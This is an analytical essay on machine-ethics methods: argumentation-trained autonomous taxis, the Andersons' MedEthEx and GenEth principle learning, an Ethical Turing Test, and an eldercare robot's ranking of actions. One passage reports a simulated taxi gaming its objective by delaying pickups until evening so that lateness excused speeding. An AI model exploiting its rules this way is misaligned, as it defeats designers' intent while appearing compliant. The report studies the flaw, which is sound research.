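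The main example is a self-driving taxi, with avatars for the taxi company and for law enforcement. Each norm has its own graph of arguments. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's argument for an exception, that the vehicle is a taxi and taxis need to pick people up, attacks this norm. Three arguments can attack this exception: the taxi is not in service, there is a parking space nearby, or the road is a high-speed one. Suppose the taxi is in service and stops on a city street next to a nearly empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so it defeats the exception. The norm therefore stands, and the taxi receives a penalty of 1 for breaking it.

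The taxi learns to estimate the expected reward and expected violations for each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one illustration, a customer is waiting at the roadside. Stopping at once would earn 100 points and driving on at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each involves a violation. Driving to the car park would earn 60 points at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, both without violations, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h.

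Training the agent this way avoids some of the problems with Jiminy. The taxi does not need the avatars after training, so the company can keep its norms private. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied. The agent also learns to anticipate violations that are several steps away.

Alcaraz tested the method in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, where the taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. It lost the other two points because it could not detect exactly when morning ended, which affected where it could stop. In another test, the status of the speeding norm changed at random, as if a person had intervened, and the taxi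 learned to adapt.

In a further test, the designer removed the penalty for taking a long time to reach the passenger. The taxi got the maximum score of 140.5 with no violations, but it did this by waiting until evening to collect anyone. A passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness was an exception to the ban on speeding. The taxi had learned to arrange the facts so that it would win the debate between the avatars, although the debate itself worked as intended.

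These tests show that a computed extension can serve as a training signal, but not that the arguments improve on a simpler rule, because Alcaraz compared only two variants of the same agent, which differed in how strictly they avoided violations. The graph about stopping is equivalent to a single rule that a vehicle must not stop on the road unless it is a taxi in service, with no parking nearby, on a road that is not high-speed. A designer who already knew all the exceptions could write that rule directly and get the same penalties. The graph is more useful when different people supply the exceptions at different times, or when nobody knows them all in advance. For the second case, the thesis includes an algorithm that learns exceptions from data. Alcaraz evaluated this algorithm on standard classification datasets.

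## The case for a simple principle learned from judged cases

A robot that uses deontic logic needs somebody to write its ethical code, and one that uses argumentation needs somebody to supply the arguments and usually a ranking. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson ask ethicists for verdicts on particular cases, which are easier to give. A program then searches for a rule that fits the verdicts. The rule considers only how much better or worse one action does than another on each duty, and the Andersons doubt that a more complicated representation would serve their purpose better.

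In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with Jeremy, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action will bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. The researchers concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, but they rejected the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They kept the idea of scoring actions with small whole numbers and turned to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties.

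### Four cases of refused treatment

Their next program, MedEthEx, advises healthcare workers about one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has rejected a recommended treatment, and the worker can either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to avoid harming the patient, to do the patient good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. They come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which also includes a fourth duty, justice, that MedEthEx leaves out.

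Each action gets a score on each duty. For not harming, 2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to preventable severe harm. The scale for doing good is similar but measures improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker thinks the decision is fully autonomous, and 1 otherwise. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

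Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them. The scores below are for not harming, doing good and autonomy, in that order. The differential is the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
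| 2. A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

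The program learned a four-clause principle from these verdicts. One action is preferable to another if the differentials meet every lower bound in at least one clause.

| Clause | Not harming | Doing good | Autonomy | Which of the 18 cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 | The nine with a fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | The four with no harm and little or no benefit at stake, two of which clause 1 also covers |
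| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 | The six with harm at stake and a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 | Case 4, and two that clause 3 also covers |

In ordinary language, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a large loss of benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it. The principle gives the right answer in the other 14 cases too, according to the project's ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues take to reflect a general consensus.

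MedEthEx got 14 new cases right after only four examples, which is less impressive than it sounds because the cases are closely related. If raising the harm or the lost benefit never makes it *more* appropriate to accept a refusal, then Case 1 settles all nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, since it has the highest stakes and accepting is still right. Cases 2, 3 and 4 settle seven of the other nine. The remaining two, in which the refusal would cause some or severe harm but no loss of benefit, are the only real guesses, and MedEthEx sensibly recommends trying again in both. The same assumption is built into every clause, because each contains only lower bounds, so doing better on a duty can never make an action less preferable.

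### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted differentials. Anderson and colleagues found that this could not reproduce the verdicts, and the training cases can be used to check this. Let n, b and a be the weights for not harming, doing good and autonomy. The right action must have a positive total, so case 1 requires 3a > 4n + 4b. Case 3 requires 2n + 2b > 2a, which is the same as 4n + 4b > 4a. Together these give 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

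A negative weight would reward the robot for overriding people's wishes, and it would also contradict the judged cases. Case 2 requires a > b and case 4 requires 2b > a. Together these imply 2b > b, so b is positive, and a is positive too because it is larger than b.

However, this result depends on the scale. In the ethicist's verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal is decisive even when the patient will die, but the scale gives it only one point more than a refusal based on false rumours. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 4 for not harming, 2 for doing good and 3 for autonomy would get all 18 cases right. A defender of weights could therefore change the scale. The Andersons' form avoids the need to find such a number, because a clause can make full autonomy decisive by itself.

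### What GenEth represents

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a more general program that starts with no duties at all and builds up a list through a dialogue with an ethicist. It uses five kinds of object:

- A *feature* is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. A whole number gives the degree to which the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
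- A *duty* is a duty to maximise or minimise one feature. Its number gives the degree to which an action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the duty. For a duty to maximise, this is the feature's own number, and for a duty to minimise, the sign changes.
- An *action* is a list of these duty scores.
- A *case* is a list of differentials between two actions. In a positive case, one subtracts the scores of the less preferable action from those of the preferable one. A negative case reverses the subtraction.
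- A *principle* is a set of alternative clauses, each of which gives a lower bound for every differential.

The general form of a principle with n duties and m clauses is:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δdᵢ is action a₁'s score on duty i minus action a₂'s, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound on Δdᵢ in clause j. If every bound in at least one clause holds, p(a₁, a₂) is true, which means a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂. A bound at the lowest possible value has no effect, so people leave it out when writing the principle.

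### Six driving cases

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver, who may be speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something. The car has five duties to maximise: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The differentials below follow this order.

| Case | Right action | Differential |
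|---|---|---|
| 1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver keeps going in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay but cannot change lanes, and a vehicle close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
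| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In case 4, taking control scores (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2), because hitting the hay would damage the car but save the driver from a worse crash. Leaving the driver in control scores (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2).

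GenEth learns by inductive logic programming (ILP), which looks for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and no negative ones. To *cover* a case is to be true of it. The program works as follows:

1. It creates a clause with every bound at its lowest possible value, which covers every pair of actions.
2. It raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, it adds another clause, again with every bound at its lowest, and raises the bounds until the clause covers at least one of those cases and no negative one.
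4. It repeats the third step until the clauses together cover every positive case.

The program runs again whenever the ethicist enters a case. At first it has only case 1 and its first three duties, with the positive case (0, 0, 2) and the negative case (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy from −2 to −1 excludes the negative case, so the first principle is just "autonomy at least −1".

Case 2 adds the negative case (0, −2, 2), which passes that test. The program excludes it by also requiring at least −1 on staying in the lane. The clause still covers case 1 but doesn't cover case 2, where the right action does worse on autonomy. A second clause, "staying in the lane at least 1", covers case 2. Its bound must be above 0 because the negative of case 1 scores 0 on staying in the lane.

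Case 3 brings in the duties about speed and harm but does not change the principle, because the first clause already covers the case and neither clause covers its negative.

Case 4 requires a wider scale for collisions and harm. Its negative, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the first clause because leaving the driver in control respects autonomy and makes no difference to lane keeping. The program therefore adds "preventing harm at least −3" to that clause. It also needs a new clause, "preventing collisions at least 1", to cover case 4 itself.

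After all six cases, the principle has five clauses. The last column lists the cases whose differentials satisfy each clause.

| Clause | Lower bounds | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying in the lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Preventing collisions ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Preventing harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| 4 | Keeping to the speed limit ≥ 1, and preventing harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Staying in the lane, autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm all ≥ −1 | 1 |

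Anderson and Anderson match case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5, but in the printed order of the clauses, case 1 matches clause 5 and case 5 matches clause 4. They also match case 4 only to clause 2, although it satisfies clause 3 as well. This second discrepancy matters more because, without clause 2, the principle would still cover all six positive cases and no negative ones. The verdicts therefore don't show that preventing a collision is ever decisive by itself, since the only case with a difference in collisions also has a large difference in harm.

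The principle fits its training cases perfectly but can still go wrong on other cases. Suppose a driver has swerved out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control would put the car back in its lane, which satisfies clause 1 regardless of the harm. Leaving the driver in control prevents harm, which satisfies clause 3. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. If an ethicist entered this case and judged that the driver should stay in control, GenEth would have to add a bound on harm to clause 1. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything a car might face, and they expect more cases to refine the principle.

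Suppose a driver slightly above the speed limit scores −1 on keeping to it, whereas the driver in case 5 scores −2. Taking control then has a differential of (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which satisfies clause 4. The car would take over from this driver, although the only speeding driver it had learned to overrule was far above the limit. The program needed to separate case 5 from its negative, and the six cases didn't show how serious an offence has to be to justify taking control.

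The Andersons chose ILP partly because it can learn from a few examples and gives a readable result. Support vector machines, a statistical method, can also handle duties that do not combine linearly, but their models give almost no explanation of their answers. A decision tree learned from the driving cases was harder to read than the ILP principle and covered fewer new cases. But wider coverage is an advantage only if the extra answers are right, and the case of the swerving driver shows that they may not be.

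### How the list of duties grows

Two cases with the same differentials must get the same verdict. If an ethicist judges them differently, either one verdict is a mistake or the cases differ in a way that the differentials do not yet capture. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale.

The Andersons tried this on the robot that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. In the first case, the patient will suffer harm without the medication, and the right action is to notify. GenEth inferred a duty to minimise harm. In the second case, the medication would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify.

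Since the right action in the second case involved less benefit, GenEth proposed a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejected this, and GenEth changed it to a duty to maximise benefit. But the right action then did no better than the wrong one on any duty, so the ethicist had to give a reason to prefer it. The ethicist gave respect for the patient's autonomy, which became the third duty.

In another case the medication would stop debilitating symptoms, and the right action was to notify. This case had the same scores as the case of slight comfort but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolved the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit from 1 to 2. Under the revised principle, notifying was preferable if it scored at least 1 better on harm or at least 3 better on benefit. Otherwise, it was usually preferable to leave the patient alone. The principle gave the same answers as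 MedEthEx for this kind of dilemma, although nobody had given GenEth the duties in advance.

Finally, the Andersons added a patient who would get only a small benefit and did not respond to the reminder. The right action was to notify. On the three existing features, this case scored the same as that of the patient who had refused a slightly comforting drug, so the ethicist added interaction as a fourth feature. Notifying now scored (0, 1, −1, 1) on harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, and not notifying scored (0, −1, 1, −1). The differential is (0, 2, −2, 2), and a new clause requires at least 1 on interaction.

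This dialogue is probably the most attractive part of the Andersons' method. An ethicist has to explain why silence differs from refusal, which someone writing a code from scratch might never have considered. The dialogue also shows how much the person contributes, since GenEth found the contradiction but the ethicist had to recognise what was missing from the numbers.

### The argument that duty scores are enough

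Anderson and Anderson want to capture the core of ethical decision-making, by which they mean the ethically relevant features and the relations between them. They admit that lists of numbers may look too simple for this. Their reply can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethically, an action is nothing more than the degrees to which it has the relevant features.
2. The list of features and their scales can grow whenever the cases require it.
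3. A principle does not need any higher-order relations between features.
4. Time and probability affect the values of features, but they are not features themselves and do not belong in the principle.

Therefore, lists of duty scores, with a principle that compares them, are enough to represent ethical preference.

The first premise is less restrictive than it looks, because almost anything can count as a feature. The doctrine of double effect, for example, forbids using harm as a means to a good end. A list that scored only the amount of harm could not express this, but an ethicist could add the feature "uses harm as a means". The comparison would stay simple, but another part of the robot would first have to work out whether an action has this feature, which may take exactly the kind of reasoning about plans and intentions that the Rensselaer group does in logic.

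The argument also needs an assumption missing from its four premises, that only the *differences* between two actions' scores matter. Suppose that in one case, one action prevents severe harm (2) and its alternative scores 0. In another case, one action prevents some harm (1) and its alternative leads to some harm (−1). The difference is 2 in both cases, so a principle cannot give different verdicts unless another duty separates them. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would have to add that distinction as a feature.

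The Andersons defend the second and third premises against the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, known for his work on decision trees. Quinlan had pointed out two weaknesses of attribute-value representation, which describes each object by a list of values. Predicate logic can also describe relations between objects, such as "this doctor prescribed that drug to this patient".

Quinlan's first objection is that the attributes are fixed in advance. The Andersons answer that GenEth's are not, since the program adds features and changes their ranges as the ethicist enters new cases. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* makes the related point that prima facie duties are a good starting point because the set can differ between domains, such as medicine and journalism. The Andersons' answer is a good one while the ethicist is building the principle. Once the robot is at work, though,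 its list is fixed until somebody changes it, and it might meet a silent patient before anyone has thought to add interaction.

The flexible list also makes the claim of sufficiency hard to test. If no two cases are exactly alike, one could fit any finite set of verdicts by adding a separate feature for each case and a clause that depends only on that feature, but such a principle would be useless for new cases. A successful fit therefore supports the Andersons only if the features are few and keep working as cases accumulate. Three duties for the 18 cases of refused treatment is better evidence than five duties for six driving cases, where there are almost as many duties as cases.

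The second objection is that every rule must be a function of the same list of attributes. The Andersons accept this description but deny that it is a weakness here, because ethical principles do seem to be expressible in this way. Their evidence is the principles they had found so far, but GenEth can produce only principles of this form, so its results could never include one that needed something richer. They conclude only that it is unclear how a higher-order representation would serve their goal better. A critic can answer them with a decision that depends on a relation no reasonable feature captures.

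A robot can respond to the passage of time even if its ethical principle does not mention time. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype on a Nao robot that reminds patients to take medication. An overseer enters the maximum harm that missing a dose could cause and the number of hours until it would occur, and does the same for the lost benefit. The robot adjusts the scores of its actions as the hours pass, so the action the principle favours can change while the principle stays the same. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extends the approach to both a simulated and a physical eldercare robot.

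Probability is harder to put into a single score. If the robot multiplied the degree of harm by its probability, a 50% chance of severe harm would score 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as certain but milder harm. The principle would then have to treat the two alike, even though a cautious ethicist might want the robot to notify the overseer only in the first case. A 10% chance of severe harm would score 0.2, which becomes 0 if the robot rounds to the nearest whole number. A finer scale would fix the rounding. A separate feature for risk could distinguish the first two cases, but uncertainty would then be one of the features again.

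Anderson and Anderson allow one exception. If ethicists agree more strongly about the cases behind one clause than about those behind another, a principle might need a probability for each clause. The Andersons suggest a probabilistic version of ILP for this.

### The comparison with deontic logic

The Andersons use the argument about duty scores against predicate logic and case-based reasoning. Case-based reasoning settles a new case by comparing it with old ones, so it would not yield the short rule they want. They object to deontic logic separately and much more briefly, saying it is too general to provide the principles a robot needs. They cite the proposal by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello as an example and add that such systems do not adhere to any particular ethical theory. The Andersons repeat this almost word for word a year later. They had also expressed concern earlier about how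 practical and efficient these logics would be.

The objection is correct about the Rensselaer proposal, which leaves the choice of code to human overseers. But the objection is about missing content, which a logic can get from elsewhere. A programmer could write the five driving clauses as premises of a deontic logic, add a rule that the car ought to take the preferable action, and use a theorem prover to derive what the car ought to do. GenEth also leaves the verdicts to humans. The approaches differ in what humans have to supply, and most ethicists would find it easier to judge six cases than to write five clauses with the right bounds.

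Deontic logic and a learned principle can be combined in some cases. Bengt Hansson's conditional obligation needs a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse, and a principle could provide one for the outcomes of a robot's actions, provided its comparisons contain no cycles. Whether a robot needs the obligations as well as the ranking depends on what it has to express, and the remark about generality does not settle this.

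### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked whether other ethicists would agree with GenEth's principles by giving five of them a multiple-choice test with 28 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from four domains, each with its own principle: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had trained on about 60% of them. The driving questions included all six training cases and two new ones, about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver with no vehicle behind who starts to brake for a bale of hay.

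Of the five ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the principles' answers. If each question offered two actions, random guessing would match about 70. The ethicist who worked on the project agreed with the principles every time. The other four disagreed on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so 95 of their 112 answers matched, or about 85%.

Questions about new cases are more informative than questions about training cases. A principle always reproduces the verdicts it was trained on, so an ethicist who disagrees with it on a training case is disagreeing with a verdict that the project supplied. Questions about training cases therefore test whether those verdicts are widely shared. Only the new questions, about 11 across the four domains, test whether the program generalises well. Someone also has to score a new dilemma on each duty before the principle can be applied, so a match with the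 ethicists' answers reflects good scoring as well as a good principle.

Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the principle on every question. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and the 17 mismatches fell on the other 11. No question had more than two mismatches, so six had two and five had one. The project's ethicist never disagreed with the principle, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two mismatches. The majority on those questions therefore depends on including the project's ethicist, who helped to build the system.

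Disagreement was greatest over reconsidering refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built to resolve. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medical ethics in 2006 partly because its experts agreed more than experts in other areas of applied ethics. The Andersons now say that an autonomous system is less likely to face this dilemma because it is so ethically sensitive, and that rewording the questions to highlight the relevant features could improve agreement. Rewording might remove misunderstandings, but it could also lead the ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses.

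An agreement rate of 85% among outsiders is still good for principles learned from so few cases. It supports the view that a short rule can reproduce many of the judgements ethicists make about narrow, well-described dilemmas. The test cannot show whether a rule is a better form than a deontic code or a set of arguments, because either would have received the same score by giving the same 28 answers.

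## One care-robot decision made by sorting and by argument

A principle compares two actions, but a robot in a care home usually has more than two to choose from. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and the research engineer Vincent Berenz therefore use a principle to sort all the actions open to their eldercare robot. The robot performs the first action in the order, then sorts again. They call such a machine a value-driven agent. Liao and the Andersons later translated this agent into assumption-based argumentation (ABA), in which arguments are deductions from assumptions, and published the numbers for one of its decisions. With those numbers, anyone can work out the decision by sorting and by argument and check whether the results match.

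### From perceptions to scores

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten yes-or-no perceptions that make up everything the robot knows about its circumstances:

- the battery is low; the battery is fully charged;
- it is time for a medication reminder; the robot has given the reminder; the patient has refused the medication;
- the patient has been immobile for a long time; the robot has tried to engage the patient; the patient is not interacting;
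- the robot has given a warning; the patient has ignored it.

The robot has six possible actions:

| Action | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Charge | Recharges its battery |
| Remind | Tells the patient that it is time for a medication, and fetches it |
| Engage | Tries to get a response from a patient who has not moved for some time |
| Warn | Tells the patient that it will notify an overseer if the refusal or silence continues |
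| Notify | Contacts the overseer after a warning has had no effect |
| Seek task | Goes back to a position where it waits for something to do |

The robot's seven duties are to honour commitments, maintain its own readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says that the duty to maintain readiness does not give the robot any moral status. The robot has to look after itself because it cannot meet its other duties with a flat battery. Susan Leigh Anderson adds that the robot never has to work out whether a situation is an ethical one, because the principle should govern all its actions, however trivial.

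A decision tree turns the perceptions into scores by asking a series of yes-or-no questions and giving an answer at the end of each branch. Ten perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although some make no sense, and for each one the tree has to supply 42 numbers, one for each pairing of an action with a duty. The project's ethicist supplies examples of situations with their scores, and a program learns the tree from them, so nobody has to write all the numbers by hand. Both the tree that scores the robot's actions and the principle that compares them are therefore learned from an ethicist's judgements.

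The tree can use only what the perceptions contain, and none of the ten perceptions records how dangerous it is to miss a dose. A patient who refuses a vitamin and a patient who refuses a heart drug produce the same perceptions, so the tree must give both cases the same scores. The Andersons' earlier medication robot did not have this problem, because an overseer entered the possible harm for each drug. Adding a perception such as "missing this dose is dangerous" would solve the problem, but the ethicist would then have to provide new examples for the tree.

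Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out how different the duties are. Readiness depends mostly on the battery's charge, which a sensor can measure, while "good" is far more abstract. They argue that robots will need various methods to gather evidence about such different things, and that researchers have hardly explored this. Even "the patient has refused" is hard to establish, since the robot has to tell "no" from "not just now".

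Dennis and Fisher describe tests on a simulator for Nao robots, in which the software chose among these six actions. By October 2018, Anderson and colleagues had added a real robot. The principle is used only to select an action. A program called Playful coordinates the behaviour needed to carry it out and passes commands to NAOqi, the Nao's own software. The designers say the robot can repeat the ethical decision about ten times a second.

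### Sorting the actions after a refusal

In the published situation, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six perceptions are false. Liao and colleagues give these scores, in which 1 stands for "some" and 2 for "much":

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
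| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive score for harm means the action helps to minimise harm. Only warning and notifying do so, since either may lead the patient to take the medication. Both put pressure on a patient who has refused it, and notifying interferes more with the patient's autonomy.

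The principle has ten clauses, each a row of lower bounds on the seven duty differentials:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
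| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Scores run from −2 to 2, so two actions can differ by at most 4 on any duty, and a bound of −4 has no effect. Under clause u7, for example, an action that does at least 1 better on harm can win however much worse it does on autonomy. It may also do up to 1 worse on commitments and up to 2 worse on good, but no worse on preventing immobility. Under clause u4, an action wins if it does at least 1 better on good, no more than 3 worse on readiness, and no worse on the other duties.

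Subtracting the second action's scores from the first's in each comparison, with the duties in the same order as before, gives the ranking:

| Comparison | Difference in scores | Clauses that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | u3, u5 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | u7 |
| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | u4 |
| Charge over engage | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | u5 |
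| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | u5, u8 |

The order is therefore warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. The other ten pairs agree with it, and no clause holds in the opposite direction for any pair, so no other order is possible. The robot tells the patient that it will notify the overseer if he keeps refusing. (Liao and colleagues also cite u8 for charging over engaging, but that clause requires a gain of at least 1 on commitments, and the two actions score the same.)

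Warning ranks above notifying only because it respects autonomy more, and above the other four actions because of the harm scores. If every harm score were 0, as it might be for a vitamin, seeking a task would rank first under u4, and the robot would leave the patient alone.

The same principle can produce almost the opposite order in other circumstances. Anderson and colleagues give a second table of scores, in which reminding honours a commitment (1), every other action breaks one (−1), and no action affects harm. Reminding scores 2 higher than any alternative on commitments, so u8 ranks it first. Applying the clauses to the rest of the table gives the order remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify. Warning and notifying fall to the bottom because they reduce the patient's autonomy somewhat and now prevent no harm.

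The calculation is tiny. Six actions make 30 ordered pairs, and checking each pair involves at most ten clauses with seven bounds each, so comparing every pair takes at most 30 × 10 × 7 = 2,100 comparisons of numbers. A good sorting method consults the principle at most ten times for six actions, which reduces the maximum to 700. The robot doesn't search for a proof, so it never has to decide what to do if one isn't found in time.

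### The same decision as a set of arguments

Liao and colleagues start from the same scores and ten clauses. For each action, their framework can contain the assumption that the action's consequences, meaning its list of scores, are acceptable. The contrary of this assumption is that they are not acceptable. The framework builds arguments from the assumptions using two kinds of rule.

Under an *action rule*, the robot should perform an action if its consequences are acceptable. Liao and colleagues construct these rules only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, which in this case are charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task. Reminding and engaging have no positive scores, so they get neither a rule nor an assumption.

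A *principle rule* comes from a comparison. If clause u7 favours warning over charging, and the consequences of warning are acceptable, then those of charging are not. Liao and colleagues list six such rules, which together with the four action rules give ten arguments:

| Argument | Assumes the acceptability of | Clause | Conclusion | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charging | | Charge | 5, 6, 7 |
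| 2 | Warning | | Warn | None |
| 3 | Notifying | | Notify | 8 |
| 4 | Seeking a task | | Seek a task | 9, 10 |
| 5 | Warning | u7 | Charging is unacceptable | None |
| 6 | Notifying | u7 | Charging is unacceptable | 8 |
| 7 | Seeking a task | u4 | Charging is unacceptable | 9, 10 |
| 8 | Warning | u5 | Notifying is unacceptable | None |
| 9 | Warning | u7 | Seeking a task is unacceptable | None |
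| 10 | Notifying | u7 | Seeking a task is unacceptable | 8 |

Arguments 2, 5, 8 and 9 assume that warning is acceptable. Nothing attacks them, so we accept all four. Argument 5 defeats the argument for charging, and argument 9 defeats 4 and 7, which depend on seeking a task. Argument 8 defeats 3, 6 and 10, the arguments that depend on notifying. This leaves {2, 5, 8, 9}, which is the only extension of each standard kind. The only action these arguments support is warning.

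The list of principle rules is incomplete. The published definition produces nine rules for these four actions instead of six, because clause u10 also favours both warning and notifying over charging, and u3 favours warning over notifying. The three extra arguments do not change the outcome, because each attacks an action that already loses.

A program can generate all the arguments from the scores and the principle whenever the situation changes, so nobody has to think of them in advance, which is one of the main burdens of argumentation. But the arguments contain no moral information that the sort lacks, because every attack restates a comparison already made with the principle. The Jiminy advisors, by contrast, could combine what several parties knew into an argument that none of them had supplied.

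### Do the two methods always agree?

Liao and colleagues state a theorem that an action comes first in some ordering by the principle if and only if it belongs to at least one extension. If only one action can come first, it belongs to every extension. The idea behind the proof is that if an action beats all its rivals, each comparison provides an attack on a rival, and these attacks defend the action against anything that attacks it.

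The theorem fails for the framework as published because the framework gives action rules only to actions that satisfy some duty. As a counterexample, let idling score 0 on every duty and let action X score (0, 1, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0). X makes the robot slightly readier but deprives the patient of a lot of good. For example, the robot might unplug the television she is enjoying so that it can use the socket.

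Idling minus X is (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). This difference satisfies clause u4, which requires at least −3 on readiness, at least 1 on good and at least 0 on everything else. It also satisfies u5. X minus idling is (0, 1, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies no clause. Clause u9 allows readiness to outweigh this much good, but only for a gain of 3, and the gain here is 1. The sort therefore puts idling first.

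In the argumentation framework, unplugging the television (X) gets an action rule because it satisfies the duty of readiness. Idling gets no rule because it satisfies no duty. The argument for X is therefore the only one, and nothing attacks it, so the framework selects X. The result is the same if X scores −1 on good instead of −2.

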